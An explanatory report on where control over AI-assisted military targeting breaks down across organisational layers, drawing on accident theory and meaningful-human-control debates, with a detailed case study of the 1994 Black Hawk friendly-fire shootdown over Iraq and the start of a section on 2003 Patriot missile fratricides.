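# Where control over AI-enabled military operations is lost across organisational layers

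## How control of a military operation is divided

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort surveillance footage, merge intelligence reports, suggest targets and steer some weapons. No single person controls such an operation. An analyst checks a report, an operator reads a screen, a commander approves a list of targets and a lawyer advises the commander. A company wrote the software, a testing office accepted it and a legislature paid for it. Each of them relies on work that others did before them, sometimes years before. When an operation kills the wrong people, the mistake may therefore have been made by someone far removed from the person who released the weapon.

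Social scientists and engineers call such an arrangement a socio-technical system, in which people, procedures, machines and institutions together produce a result that none of them produces alone. The idea goes back to a 1951 study of British coal mines by Eric Trist, a psychologist, and Ken Bamforth, a former miner. Miners had previously worked in pairs or small groups that cut, loaded and propped their own stretch of coal. Mechanised "longwall" mining split the job among three shifts, each responsible for its own stage. The machinery worked, but productivity stayed low and absence was common. Trist and Bamforth attributed these problems to a poor fit between the machines and the organisation around them. Each shift inherited the previous shift's mistakes and had no way to resolve them with the men who had made them.

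A military operation has organisational layers, each of which constrains the one below it, as a commander's rules constrain a pilot. Seven of these layers matter for the use of AI in war.

| Layer | Who or what belongs to it | What it settles for the others |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors and databases | Drones, satellites, intercepted messages, target records, lists of protected sites | Which places and people appear at all, and how old the record is |
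| Software | Programs that detect, merge, score and rank | What reaches the screen, and in what order |
| Operator | Analysts, pilots, drone crews, air-defence crews | Which outputs go forward and which meet a challenge |
| Command | Commanders, their staffs and legal advisers | Objectives, rules of engagement, approval of targets |
| Supplier | Developers, contractors, and the integrators who fit an AI system into existing software and procedures | What the software can do, and when it changes |
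| Department | The defence ministry, with its purchasing and testing offices | Policy, contracts, standards for testing and training |
| Legislature | Parliament or Congress and its committees | Law, money, and the power to demand explanations |

The list is not a strict chain of command. A commander in the field cannot order a company's engineers to change a model, because the company answers to the department through a contract. Software is formally below the operator, but it determines what the operator sees.

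### The targeting cycle

Most of these layers are involved in targeting, the process by which a military selects and ranks targets and matches a response to each. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) divides the American process into six phases, which overlap and repeat. Commanders must follow this doctrine unless they judge that exceptional circumstances call for something else.

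Phase 1 sets the commander's objectives. The president and the secretary of defense give strategic direction. The joint force commander, who leads the forces of all the services in the operation, turns that direction into guidance on which kinds of target come first, what evidence identifies a target, what forces may do to it, and who may approve targets on the commander's behalf. AI has a small role here, although *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) notes that vendors advertise language models for drafting briefings and reports.

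Phase 2 is target development, in which staff identify and check a place or person and nominate it for attack. Intelligence analysts and targeting specialists do most of this work, with help from national agencies and allies. They start with a whole target system, such as an air-defence network or a fuel industry, and work down to its parts. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) describes the equivalent NATO process, drawing on documents, exercises and conversations with more than fifty practitioners. It reports that analysis of one system can take many months, and that some practitioners consider targeting 85 to 90 percent an intelligence job. After the analysis, staff vet each target by checking whether the intelligence is correct, and validate it by checking whether an attack would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law. A working group reviews the candidates,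 and a board of advisers and service representatives discusses them with the commander.

AI is used most heavily at this point, because analysts have far more data than they can read. In Ekelhof's account, a single drone video feed occupied at least three technicians, and analysts got through only 10 to 15 percent of the material. They spent 80 percent of their time on chores such as counting objects and typing entries into spreadsheets. The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 to automate some of that work. Current systems go further, such as MetaConstellation from the American company Palantir, which Wood and colleagues describe as merging satellite images, radar, ship-tracking signals and social media posts. Palantir advertises automatic alerts whenever the data match rules that users have written, so a rule someone wrote months ago can determine what an analyst looks at today.

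An image-recognition model's accuracy on single images is a poor guide to its accuracy on a whole task. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026), in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, give an example from industrial inspection. A model classifies 95 percent of individual images correctly, but inspecting each item requires 30 images. The chance of at least one error per item is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 78.5 percent. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, and one misclassified image does not necessarily make the verdict on the item wrong. Still, a target file that relies on many automatic detections has the same weakness.

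In phase 3, capabilities analysis, specialists match weapons to targets and estimate the likely harm to civilians. Software has helped with both for many years. Ekelhof mentions the Capability Analysis Tool, which calculates a weapon's effect, and DCiDE, which estimates collateral damage. The estimate of civilian harm depends on phase 2. If the file describes a building as a barracks, specialists estimate the harm from striking a barracks, even if the description is wrong.

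In phase 4, the commander's decision, the joint force commander gives final approval to the ranked list of targets, and the air, land, sea or special operations component receives its share. A military lawyer, the staff judge advocate, advises on the law of war and the rules of engagement, and civil affairs staff advise on protecting civilians. Software can generate and rank courses of action for the commander to choose from.

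Units then plan and carry out the attack in phase 5. They find the target, fix its position, track it, confirm the decision to strike, engage it and assess the result. AI may take over part of the final approach when a drone loses the radio link to its operator. Phase 6 is combat assessment of what the operation achieved, and the results feed back into phase 1. The image models that detect changes in buildings can help here, but Ekelhof warns that harm to civilians may not be visible from the air and may require an inspection on the ground. Commanders can therefore begin the next cycle without knowing that the last one harmed civilians.

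Some attacks go through a shortened version of this process. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that come up during the current day's operations. The Joint Chiefs of Staff apply the same general standards to it, but accept that staff may know less about the target before the strike. In self-defence, the crew of an air-defence battery may have only seconds to act, and control then depends on what designers, trainers and planners decided beforehand.

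### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Most of the AI in this cycle is decision support, meaning systems that gather, rank or recommend while a human formally decides. The earliest, in the 1970s, relied on hand-built decision trees, but developers now increasingly train these systems on data. By contrast, the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".

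A weapon can meet that definition without AI. Schraagen, in *Bounded Autonomy*, gives the example of Phalanx and Goalkeeper, automatic guns from the 1970s that defend ships against missiles. The crew sets limits for speed and angle of approach and switches the gun on, and the gun then fires at anything within those limits, including friendly aircraft. A loitering munition, which circles over an area until it finds a target such as an enemy radar, also meets the definition. A person using these weapons picks only a class of targets, rather than a particular target as with an ordinary guided missile. Having an override switch doesn't change whether a weapon meets the definition.

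Militaries have so far used autonomous weapons mainly against missiles and aircraft, in places with few civilians. Sari (2026) expects machine learning to extend their use to more kinds of targets and places. Diplomats have concentrated on these weapons because the machine carries out the last step before someone is killed.

A decision-support system may determine the outcome even though a person takes the last step. Ekelhof argues that software that selects the data an analyst sees, or labels a figure in a video as a combatant, can shape the list of approved targets as much as any function inside a weapon, and possibly more. The worry is that people will accept a machine's output without enough checking, a tendency called automation bias. A system's category therefore shows who acts last, but not who, if anyone, is in control.

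### Hierarchies and control loops

Two theories from the study of industrial accidents help explain how control of a military operation is divided. In 1997 the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen published *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* to explain why disasters happen in organisations full of competent people. He drew a hierarchy of six levels: government, regulators and associations, the company, its management, its staff and, at the bottom, the hazardous work itself. Control depends both on laws, policies and plans passing down the hierarchy and on reports about what is happening passing up.

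Rasmussen argued that people at every level work under pressure to save money and effort. A saving that makes sense in one office can remove a safety margin that another relies on, possibly without either office knowing. Such savings add up over the years until an ordinary mistake triggers a disaster. A closely related idea is practical drift, in which local practice slowly departs from written procedure. Rasmussen also observed that technology changes faster than management, and management faster than law. This is particularly relevant to software that a supplier can update in an afternoon.

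Problems can also arise between levels. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, studied drone swarms in disaster response, a technology that armed forces are also developing. He describes how a principle such as human control becomes an office procedure and then a prompt on a dashboard. The operator who clicks the prompt remains formally responsible but may have lost any practical chance to interrupt or disagree. In that case, the steps each level took to ensure human control have not given the operator control over the decision.

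Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, turned this picture into a method of analysis, which she set out at length in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). Her basic unit is the control loop, a cycle in which a controller acts on a process, receives feedback and adjusts its next action. A pilot controls an aircraft in this way, a headquarters controls its squadrons, and a department controls a supplier through contracts and tests. To do so a controller needs four things:

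- a goal, such as destroying a depot without harming the people next door;
- means to act, including the authority and the time to say no;
- an accurate process model, which is what the controller believes about the state of the thing it controls;
- feedback that arrives soon enough to correct the model.

Leveson also lists four ways in which a control action can be unsafe. The controller may fail to provide an action that safety requires, or may provide one that creates a danger. It may provide the right action too early, too late or in the wrong order, or it may stop an action too soon or continue it for too long. Separately, a sound instruction may fail to take effect at a lower level.

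If the controller is a machine, its process model needs the same scrutiny. Stadelmann and colleagues explain that nearly all machine-learning systems in use stop learning before their users receive them. Such a system can process new images, but the way it interprets them doesn't change until the supplier retrains it. Feedback from the battlefield must therefore reach the supplier before the model can improve.

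Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, divide the loop into sensing, deciding and intervening, and identify typical faults in each. Information can be biased, coarse or late, decisions can be rigid or never made, and actions can happen at the wrong time or place. They add that control is always relative to someone and to some level. A crew may have full control of its weapon while the headquarters above it has lost control of the operation.

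In an invented example, an analyst correctly enters a walled yard in a target database in March as a militia vehicle depot. Routine surveillance of the yard ends in April. In May the militia leaves and a bus company moves in. A second analyst notices the buses and writes to the office that keeps the database, but nobody has checked that mailbox since the last staff rotation. In June an image-recognition model detects rows of large vehicles in the yard, matches them to the record and gives the target a high score. The operator sees the score and forwards the file. The legal adviser reads in the file that the yard is a military depot. The commander approves the target together with thirty others. Aircraft bomb the yard that night, and a drone that was due to photograph it does not arrive until the next morning.

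The commander had a goal and the means to act, including the power to refuse. The commander's process model was wrong, and it stayed wrong because the second analyst's feedback never arrived. The approval created a danger, but the other unsafe actions in Leveson's list also occurred: nobody ordered the record deleted, the surveillance stopped too soon, and the new photographs came too late. Each person could show that they had done their own task properly with the information they had. An inquiry that looked only at the commander would find an honest mistake but miss the problem with the mailbox.

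### Meaningful human control

Diplomats and campaigners approached control through weapons law. In United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, many of them adopted the phrase "meaningful human control" without agreeing on what it meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) gave the phrase a philosophical definition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven first argue there that having a person "in the loop" is not enough, because that person may press a button by reflex when a light comes on, may lack the information to do anything else, or may misjudge what the machine can do. Stadelmann and colleagues say that, for military AI in particular, the right to veto a decision does not amount to meaningful control either.

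Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's definition has two conditions. One of them, tracking, requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people designing and deploying it and to the relevant facts in its environment. They borrow a test from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. For example, a system tracks whether children are present at a target if it would report them if, and only if, they were there. Its behaviour must then change as the humans' reasons require. A system can fail this test despite an excellent record. One image classifier reliably told wolves from huskies, but researchers found that it was responding to snow. Most of the wolves in its training pictures had snow behind them, so it would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf.

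The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them answerable for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but consider the commander responsible for its use, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. They all mean well, but none of them meets the condition because none has both kinds of understanding. The result is a responsibility gap, a harm for which no person seems to meet the usual conditions for blame.

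The reasons that a system tracks may be those of a designer, a commander or a legislator rather than the operator. Meaningful control does not guarantee good conduct, so some wrongful strikes are not failures of control. For example, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control of it, and is culpable because of that control.

Scholars disagree about how close the human must be to the attack. Peter Asaro, a critic of autonomous weapons, holds that an operator must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Mark Roorda replies that commanders who follow NATO's targeting procedures keep enough control even if nobody intervenes at the moment of attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control can work at a distance, but they doubt that the procedures suffice. A commander would have to judge, among other things,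 whether the weapon can comply with the law in the particular terrain, whether staff could switch it off in time, whether the enemy could tamper with its software and how well its operators are trained. Commanders may lack the knowledge to make these judgements even when the rules require them to have it.

Ekelhof questions both sides' assumption that the person who operates an ordinary weapon controls what it does. She works through a routine mission in *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the law blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross. An F-16 pilot has to hit a military compound with satellite-guided bombs at night, in cloud and heavy rain. Intelligence staff, lawyers and a commander have already approved the target. The pilot receives a file with the coordinates, an estimate of collateral damage and a recommended weapon, then flies to where the bombs can reach the compound.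 The aircraft's computer suggests when to release them, and the pilot presses the switch. The pilot never sees the target, gathers intelligence about it or carries out a legal analysis.

The pilot in this example uses no AI, yet does little more than press a button when a computer suggests it. If meaningful control had to lie with the person who releases the weapon, much ordinary bombing would lack it. Ekelhof concludes that control over targeting was spread among many people well before AI arrived, and that the question should be whether the military organisation as a whole controls its critical decisions. The Center for Naval Analyses, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, reached a similar view from data on American drone strikes in Pakistan and Afghanistan. It found that reducing civilian casualties depended on the entire process of an attack, including planning and training,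 and not just on the aircraft.

Ekelhof's interviews and observations are good evidence of how Western officers understand their procedures, but weaker evidence that the procedures work in a fast or chaotic campaign. She herself expects a process with so many people in it to produce mistakes. Involving many people gives more chances to catch an error, but it may also leave one person with knowledge of the system and another with responsibility for its use. An organisation can therefore have a reviewer at every stage and still not meet the tracing condition, which requires one person to have both.

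### Where to look for a failure

Each of these views would lead an investigator to examine something different. Following Rasmussen, the investigator would examine the pressure on each level and the reports that should have passed upward, long before the day of the accident. Using Leveson's method, they would go through the controllers one at a time and ask what each believed and why the belief seemed reasonable. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would have them find out what the system was actually responding to, and whether anyone both understood it and felt answerable for it. Following Ekelhof, they would examine target development, where the decisive choice may come before anyone has picked a weapon. The Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway* looks further back. It describes a hypothetical autonomous weapon that kills six noncombatants, and considers the developers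 who designed it and the planner who authorised it for that campaign as well as the operator.

Analysing a loss of control means answering three questions: which layer failed, which of the four conditions was missing there (the goal, the means to act, the accurate process model or the feedback), and who in that layer or the next could have noticed in time. These questions apply to the 1994 shootdown of two American helicopters over Iraq, which did not involve AI, as much as to a strike on a target that software recommended.

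## The 1994 Black Hawk shootdown in Iraq

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The sky was clear, and an American radar aircraft was responsible for controlling both the fighters and the helicopters. AI played no part, but the shootdown is the most fully analysed failure of control across military layers. An Air Force accident board heard 137 witnesses in six weeks. Congress later had its audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), examine the board's work, and GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997) draws on interviews with more than 160 people. Researchers have since used the case to test methods of accident analysis. *Two Causal Analyses of the Black Hawk Shootdown during Operation Provide Comfort* (Ladkin and Stuphorn) works out the causes from the board's summary. *Human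 Factors Analysis of Accidents in System of Systems* (Blane, Rafferty and Stanton, 2012) uses the case to review how well several methods handle accidents that involve many systems.

The aircraft belonged to Operation Provide Comfort, which the United States and 12 other countries began in 1991 to protect Kurds in northern Iraq. The coalition barred Iraqi aircraft from a no-fly zone north of the 36th parallel. Air Force fighters based at Incirlik in Turkey patrolled the zone. Army helicopters flew from another Turkish base to Zakhu, a village just inside Iraq where the Army had a forward headquarters, and sometimes on to Kurdish towns. The radar aircraft was an AWACS (Airborne Warning and Control System), a converted Boeing 707 that circled over Turkey. Its crew tracked the aircraft in the zone, identified unknown ones and warned coalition pilots of threats.

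That morning the Black Hawks entered the zone, reported to the AWACS and landed at Zakhu. Half an hour later they took off for Irbil, deep inside the zone, and reported again. They carried American, British, French and Turkish officers, Kurdish representatives and an American political adviser. Their route ran through a valley, where mountains soon hid them from the AWACS radar.

The F-15s entered the zone about an hour after the helicopters first did, with orders to search it for hostile aircraft. Two minutes later, the lead pilot's radar picked up a low, slow-moving aircraft. He reported it, and an AWACS controller told him there was nothing on the screen there. He queried the contact electronically and got no lasting friendly reply. After a second report, a controller confirmed radar returns there but didn't mention friendly helicopters. Each F-15 then made one pass to identify the aircraft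 visually. The lead pilot announced two "Hinds", Soviet-designed helicopters that Iraq flew, and asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman answered "tally two". The lead pilot told the AWACS that he was engaging, and each F-15 fired one missile, about eight minutes after the first radar contact.

### The failures at each layer

The electronic query used Identification Friend or Foe, a system in which one aircraft sends a signal and the other's equipment automatically returns a code. In Mode I, the most general of its several modes, the coalition used one code inside the no-fly zone and another outside it. The Black Hawks were still transmitting the outside code. Other Black Hawk pilots told GAO that they routinely did the same and that nobody had ever corrected them.

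The wrong Mode I code was probably not why the F-15s received no Mode I reply, although having two codes was a real flaw in the arrangements. The president of the accident board concluded that the code was the reason, but GAO found that he was mistaken. An Air Force task force had worked through the settings that the lead pilot described and found that, on some of his attempts, the F-15 should have displayed any Mode I or Mode II reply, whatever the code. The helicopters' Mode II codes were correct, and the AWACS was receiving replies in both modes at the time. Nobody has explained why the F-15s did not receive them, or why Mode IV, a more secure check, showed a friendly reply for only about a second.

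Radio contact would have been a second safeguard, but the helicopters stayed on the frequency for traffic on its way to the zone, while the F-15s used the frequency for traffic inside the zone. A shared frequency would not have been enough, because the F-15s' radios hopped between frequencies to defeat jamming and the helicopters' radios could not follow. F-15 pilots had standing orders to turn this feature off for certain types of aircraft, but the Black Hawk was not on the list. According to *Engineering a Safer World*, one of the two helicopters did have a compatible radio, but the Air Force headquarters had refused to supply the codes for it because not all of the Army's helicopters had the equipment.

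The two services also failed to share their flight plans. The Air Force published a daily order with each aircraft's times and codes, but because Army missions changed from day to day, the entry for the Black Hawks read only "as required". The Army's daily reports came too late for the next day's order, and there was no procedure for passing them to the Air Force planners. A staff officer had once coordinated the two headquarters, but a reorganisation in 1991 eliminated his post and nobody took over his duties. By April 1994 the helicopter detachment had not sent anyone to the weekly scheduling meeting for three or four months.

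This gap made an exemption for the Black Hawks dangerous. The written rules barred all coalition aircraft from entering the zone until fighters had searched it. Commanders had officially exempted the Black Hawks because they went to Zakhu so often, but nobody told the F-15 pilots. The pilots therefore had good reason to think that any aircraft they met on the first flight of the day was not friendly.

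Aboard the AWACS, an en-route controller handled aircraft travelling to and from the zone, and another controller handled those inside it. The en-route controller normally kept control of the helicopters even after they had crossed the border. A separate surveillance section believed it was responsible only for the area south of the 36th parallel. The controllers believed that surveillance had to identify unknown aircraft everywhere, and Air Force regulations supported them. *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model* (Leveson, Allen and Storey, 2002) adds that the crew had never worked together before. They had done one of two required simulator sessions, with some members absent and with out-of-date maps. Two instructors were on board to help them with local practice, but one was taking a break in the galley and the other was reading and napping in the rest area.

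When the helicopters' signals faded, the surveillance officer put an arrow on the screen of the senior director, who supervised the controllers, to point out their last known position. He did not respond, and the arrow disappeared automatically after sixty seconds. The en-route controller deleted the helicopters' symbol a minute after the F-15s entered the zone. The senior director later explained that the crew did not know where the helicopters were and did not want to send commanders on the ground a false picture. But deleting the symbol also removed the last visible reminder that friendly helicopters were in the zone. Friendly identification signals began to reappear about seven minutes before the missiles hit and were continuous for two of those minutes.

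The visual check came last. The lead pilot told GAO that he looked at the helicopters for three or four seconds, and the wingman said two or three. The Black Hawks were green and carried American flags, whereas Iraqi Hinds were brown and tan. But the Black Hawks had large fuel tanks on their sides that looked like a Hind's weapons. None of the pilots' training pictures showed a Black Hawk with these tanks, and the Army had taken its photographs from the ground, an angle that fighter pilots never see. The accident board re-enacted and filmed the encounter with similar aircraft, and concluded that the pilots were unlikely to have made out the markings at such speeds and distances.

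The Airborne Command Element, an officer aboard the AWACS who represented the commander of air operations, also had the authority to stop an attack. The rules required pilots to report to him if they intercepted an unidentified aircraft. About a week before the shootdown, F-15 pilots had at first ignored such an officer when he told them to break off an intercept. The director of operations then told the F-15 unit's representative that the Airborne Command Element's word was final. On 14 April the pilots did not contact him. He had overheard them and was considering whether the Iraqis were setting a trap, but he did not expect the pilots to fire so quickly and said nothing.

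The officials who ran the operation told GAO that there was no reason to hurry. The mission director calculated that the F-15s could have flown back to Turkish airspace, refuelled and returned before the helicopters reached the 36th parallel. The task force commander, Brigadier General Jeffrey Pilkington, believed the F-15 pilots rushed because of rivalry with F-16 pilots, who had made the operation's only previous shootdown. Two F-16s were due in the zone 10 to 15 minutes after the F-15s. Neither F-15 pilot confirmed that rivalry was a motive.

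Before the shootdown, Pilkington had asked the general commanding the 17th Air Force several times for an experienced F-15 pilot, because nobody at his headquarters knew the F-15 community well. The general replied that he could not spare one, but the task force got one after the shootdown.

### Practical drift

Scott Snook, an Army officer with a doctorate in organisational behaviour, had himself been a victim of friendly fire. In *Friendly Fire* (2000), his book about the shootdown, he asked why so many competent people had departed from procedure without anyone noticing. His answer was a four-step process he called practical drift, the "slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure".

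First, planners write rules for an operation that has barely begun, and they have to guess at the conditions. They plan for the worst day, when units depend closely on each other and a mistake by one can kill members of another. The safety manual on the International Civil Aviation Organization's Uniting Aviation website traces drift to this stage, when designers assume that nearly everything will go as planned.

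The units then start work and find that most days are nothing like the worst case. Helicopters and fighters seldom meet, so a careful handover between controllers takes time and seems to achieve nothing.

In the third step, each unit adjusts its practice to its own task. Maritime Safety Innovation Lab's *The Anatomy of Drift* theorises that people develop workarounds because the rules are general and fixed, while the work is local and keeps changing. Nothing goes wrong, and newcomers learn the workarounds as the normal way to do the job. The clearest example is the en-route controllers' habit of keeping control of the helicopters, which Leveson and colleagues think probably arose to save two handovers on short trips across the border. The AWACS carried instructors to teach new crews how things were really done, which suggests that commanders knew practice differed from training.

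In the last step, the units turn out to depend on each other, but each follows its own local habits while assuming that the others are following the original rules. The F-15 pilots expected an empty zone because the rules required fighters to enter first. The Black Hawk pilots thought that the AWACS was tracking them. Each habit had worked well within its own unit, but the habits were dangerous in combination.

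Sources differ on how unusual the flight to Irbil was. Leveson and colleagues write that the helicopters normally stayed near the border, so such a long flight broke the pattern that the controllers' habit relied on. *Engineering a Safer World* describes such flights as frequent over the previous three years. If that is right, the habit had long been unsafe, and only luck or timing had kept fighters and helicopters apart.

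Practical drift explains only part of the case. The exemption for the Black Hawks and the 1991 reorganisation were both official decisions. Leveson and colleagues call this kind of problem asynchronous evolution, in which one part of a system changes and the parts that depend on it do not. Drift also does not describe the pilots' failure to contact the officer on the AWACS well. They had read the rule, and the director of operations had repeated it to their unit a week before. GAO could not establish that the wingman, who commanded the squadron, had been at that meeting, but officials said the whole fighter community knew about it. The officials called the pilots' failure a lack of discipline.

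### False beliefs and missing feedback

Leveson and colleagues examined the operation from the aircraft up to the European command, using the control loop described earlier. At each level, they identified the rule that should have kept people safe, the action that broke it, and what the controller believed at the time.

The lead F-15 pilot believed that no friendly helicopters were in the zone. The daily order and the rule that fighters went first had led him to believe this, as had the command officer on the AWACS, who told him just before he entered that nothing had changed since his briefing. Three kinds of feedback could have corrected him. The first was the electronic reply, which was missing or too brief. The second was his own visual check, but he looked at the helicopters too briefly and from a bad angle, and with the wrong pictures in mind he saw what he expected. The third was his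 wingman's ambiguous call, "tally two". The lead pilot took it as agreement that these were Hinds, but the wingman later said he had only meant that he could see two helicopters. Fighter pilots try to keep radio calls short, which made it less likely that either would ask what the other meant.

Evidence about what the pilot believed is weak. He forgot to switch on his cockpit tape, and his account of the electronic checks changed between the day of the shootdown and his testimony nine days later, when he faced possible criminal charges. Leveson and colleagues accept that nobody can be certain of his reasons. Their method can still show that the information he received was wrong, because that finding does not depend on his honesty.

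The en-route controller knew that the Black Hawks were in the zone but wrongly thought that they were close to the border. Their crews had told him that they were going to "Lima", the code name for Irbil, but he did not know which town that was and did not look it up. After the accident he had to search for the list of code names, which was in the surveillance section at the back of his own aircraft. His radar display did not show the helicopters' real position, because the mountains blocked the signal and the computer kept moving their symbol at their last known speed and direction. The controller for the zone might have asked where they were going, but nobody had told him about the flight.

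Pilkington, who led the task force, believed that the services were coordinating their flights properly. He often rode in the Black Hawks, and the AWACS appeared to follow those flights well. He also flew with an F-16 squadron and saw the helicopters' schedule at its briefings, so he assumed that every squadron received it. But the head of that squadron had obtained the schedule on his own initiative, because his pilots sometimes flew low enough to meet helicopters. The F-15 squadron flew high and had not asked for it. The briefings gave Pilkington an accurate picture of the squadron he visited but a misleading one of the rest, and he had no formal audit that would have shown him the difference.

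People at lower levels had information that could have corrected these beliefs. Six months earlier, helicopter pilots had complained that fighters were locking radar onto them too often, and had said they urgently needed to be able to talk to the fighter pilots. The Army installed suitable radios only after the shootdown.

The control-loop analysis is useful because it describes each mistake as something a commander could repair, such as a missing schedule or an unread complaint. However, an Air Force official counted more than 130 mistakes, and the analysis does not measure how much each one mattered. It also does not explain why two experienced pilots did not take a second look.

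### The search for a guilty officer

The military justice system instead considered whether any particular officer had committed an offence. Two Air Force commands investigated 14 officers. A court martial tried only one of them, Captain Jim Wang, the AWACS senior director, for dereliction of duty, and acquitted him. Another officer received a reprimand as a formal punishment without trial. Nine received administrative letters of reprimand, admonition or counselling, and three faced no action.

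Other people's actions affected each officer's case. The investigator of the AWACS crew advised against charging them with negligent homicide because the pilots' misidentification was an independent act that the crew could not have foreseen. Another investigator charged the wingman, Lieutenant Colonel Randy May, with negligent homicide and dereliction. At May's hearing, a military judge decided that the lead pilot, Captain Eric Wickson, had probably announced the attack before May gave his unclear answer. That would mean Wickson had already relieved May of the duty to identify the helicopters, and the Air Force dropped the charges. Wickson testified at the hearing with immunity for what he said there. Both pilots received letters of reprimand.

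The disciplinary outcome changed again in August 1995, sixteen months after the shootdown and six days after the victims' families spoke at a congressional hearing. The Air Force chief of staff found that several officers' performance reviews did not mention their failures. He wrote critical letters for the files of seven officers, including the general who had commanded the air component and Pilkington, who had already received a letter of admonition and lost his command. He also barred the two pilots from flying duties for three years and three of the AWACS officers from controlling aircraft for at least three years.

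A search for individual fault finds errors that matter, but it ends once it has explained each person's conduct. The pilots broke a rule they knew, looked too briefly and fired without need. The director of operations told GAO that greater discipline might have prevented the deaths. Such a search would not have found the missing liaison officer or the Black Hawk's absence from the radio list. An Air Force task force set out mainly to learn whether the shootdown was an isolated incident. It named two failures, both in crew performance: the AWACS crew's inaccurate picture of the airspace and the pilots' misidentification. It concluded that the accident did not point to a larger problem in the Air Force, which is hard to reconcile with the retraining of every AWACS crew and hundreds of other corrections.

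Leveson has argued that accident analysis should go beyond blame and help engineers learn from all the factors involved, but a focus on the organisation can hide evidence about individuals. The accident board knew that the pilots had a duty to report to the command officer but left this out of its report. Its legal adviser explained that the officer already knew about the intercept, and that the board considered the whole operation so degraded that it concentrated on command failures. The board also repeated a former commander's statement that the officer had no authority to decide anything, although better-placed witnesses had contradicted it. GAO thought these facts might have influenced the disciplinary proceedings but accepted that they would not have changed the board's account of the causes. It could not examine the proceedings fully because the Defense Department refused to let it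 interview the officers who had decided the cases.

The two kinds of inquiry are compatible if they remain separate. An organisation can have poor procedures and a pilot who should have made another pass. May himself later said that they should have made one.

### Normal accidents and high reliability

Whether better management could have prevented the shootdown depends partly on an older dispute in sociology. Charles Perrow, who had studied the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will sometimes fail disastrously, however well people run them. These systems are complex, so small faults combine in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot see in time. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that one event quickly leads to the next and leaves little slack for correction. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow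 from the structure of the system, not because they are common. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add parts that can interact.

He also saw a conflict over who should decide. In a complex system, the people on the spot need freedom to investigate a strange fault, but a tightly coupled system needs strict central rules because nobody has time to improvise. An organisation that needs both the freedom and the rules will struggle to provide them.

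High-reliability research began with the observation that some organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, do dangerous work with few accidents. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and later Karl Weick studied these organisations and credited frequent training, staff who check and back each other up, close attention to small errors, and letting the person with the most relevant knowledge decide, whatever their rank. On this view, organisations can prevent disasters if they work at it constantly. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) argues that these conclusions are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems.

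Snook called the shootdown a normal accident in a highly reliable organisation, using terms from both normal accident theory and high-reliability research. Before that day, the operation's aircraft had flown more than 50,000 hours over more than 1,000 days without a major accident. The operation had many of the features high-reliability researchers recommend, including experienced crews, instructors for newcomers and several independent checks on any attack.

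The case supports Perrow's argument about complexity more than his argument about coupling. An exemption, a missing list entry, a deleted symbol and a pair of fuel tanks were each harmless alone, and no one in the operation could see all of them. But the system was not inherently tightly coupled. The rules of engagement existed to give commanders time, and the pilots used it up by rushing. The helicopters were slow and posed no threat, so the fighters could have left to refuel and come back.

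The shootdown exposes a weakness in high-reliability theory's reliance on backup. Backup works when a second person checks independently, but on the AWACS each person could assume that another was watching the helicopters. *Friendly Fire*, in its chapter on the AWACS crew, calls this problem the "fallacy of social redundancy". The advice to let the best-informed person decide would not have been enough either. The pilots were closest to the helicopters but had the worst information, while the distant AWACS crew received the friendly signals but did not interpret them. Three years without an accident had also hidden the problems from the commanders, so the safety record was poor evidence that operations were under control.

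Supporters of the theory can reply that this organisation neglected what they recommend. It had received complaints about radar locks, held a meeting about flight discipline after several near misses, and seen pilots ignore an order a week before the shootdown. A more attentive organisation would have treated these as warnings. The reply is fair, but it makes the theory difficult to test, since any organisation that has a disaster can be judged not to have been attentive enough. Perrow's theory has a similar weakness, because it predicts an accident at some time, and neither a disaster nor a long period without one can refute that.

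The repairs made after the accident are better evidence of whether it was avoidable than the record before it. Starting the next day, commanders added helicopter flight times to the daily order, restricted attacks on helicopters, provided radios that could reach the fighters and had white stripes painted on the Black Hawks' rotor blades. None of this needed new technology or much money, so this particular accident was probably avoidable. Yet in October 1995, after eighteen months of such repairs, a team inspecting the operation made another 166 recommendations.

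## Patriot missile batteries in the 2003 Iraq war

Nine years after the Black Hawk shootdown, American forces again fired on friendly aircraft during operations over Iraq, but this time software made the first identification. In March and April 2003, Patriot batteries, the US Army's main ground-based defence against aircraft and missiles, shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. An American F-16 also attacked a Patriot radar that had locked on to it. Patriot's software followed rules written by engineers and did not learn from data. But like many users of AI today, Patriot crews had to supervise a fast machine and catch its occasional errors.

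Much of the public evidence comes from a British board of inquiry, the Defense Science Board (which advises the US secretary of defense), and John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. Hawley studied the shootdowns at the request of the general in charge of the Army's air-defence centre.

### How Patriot identified and engaged targets

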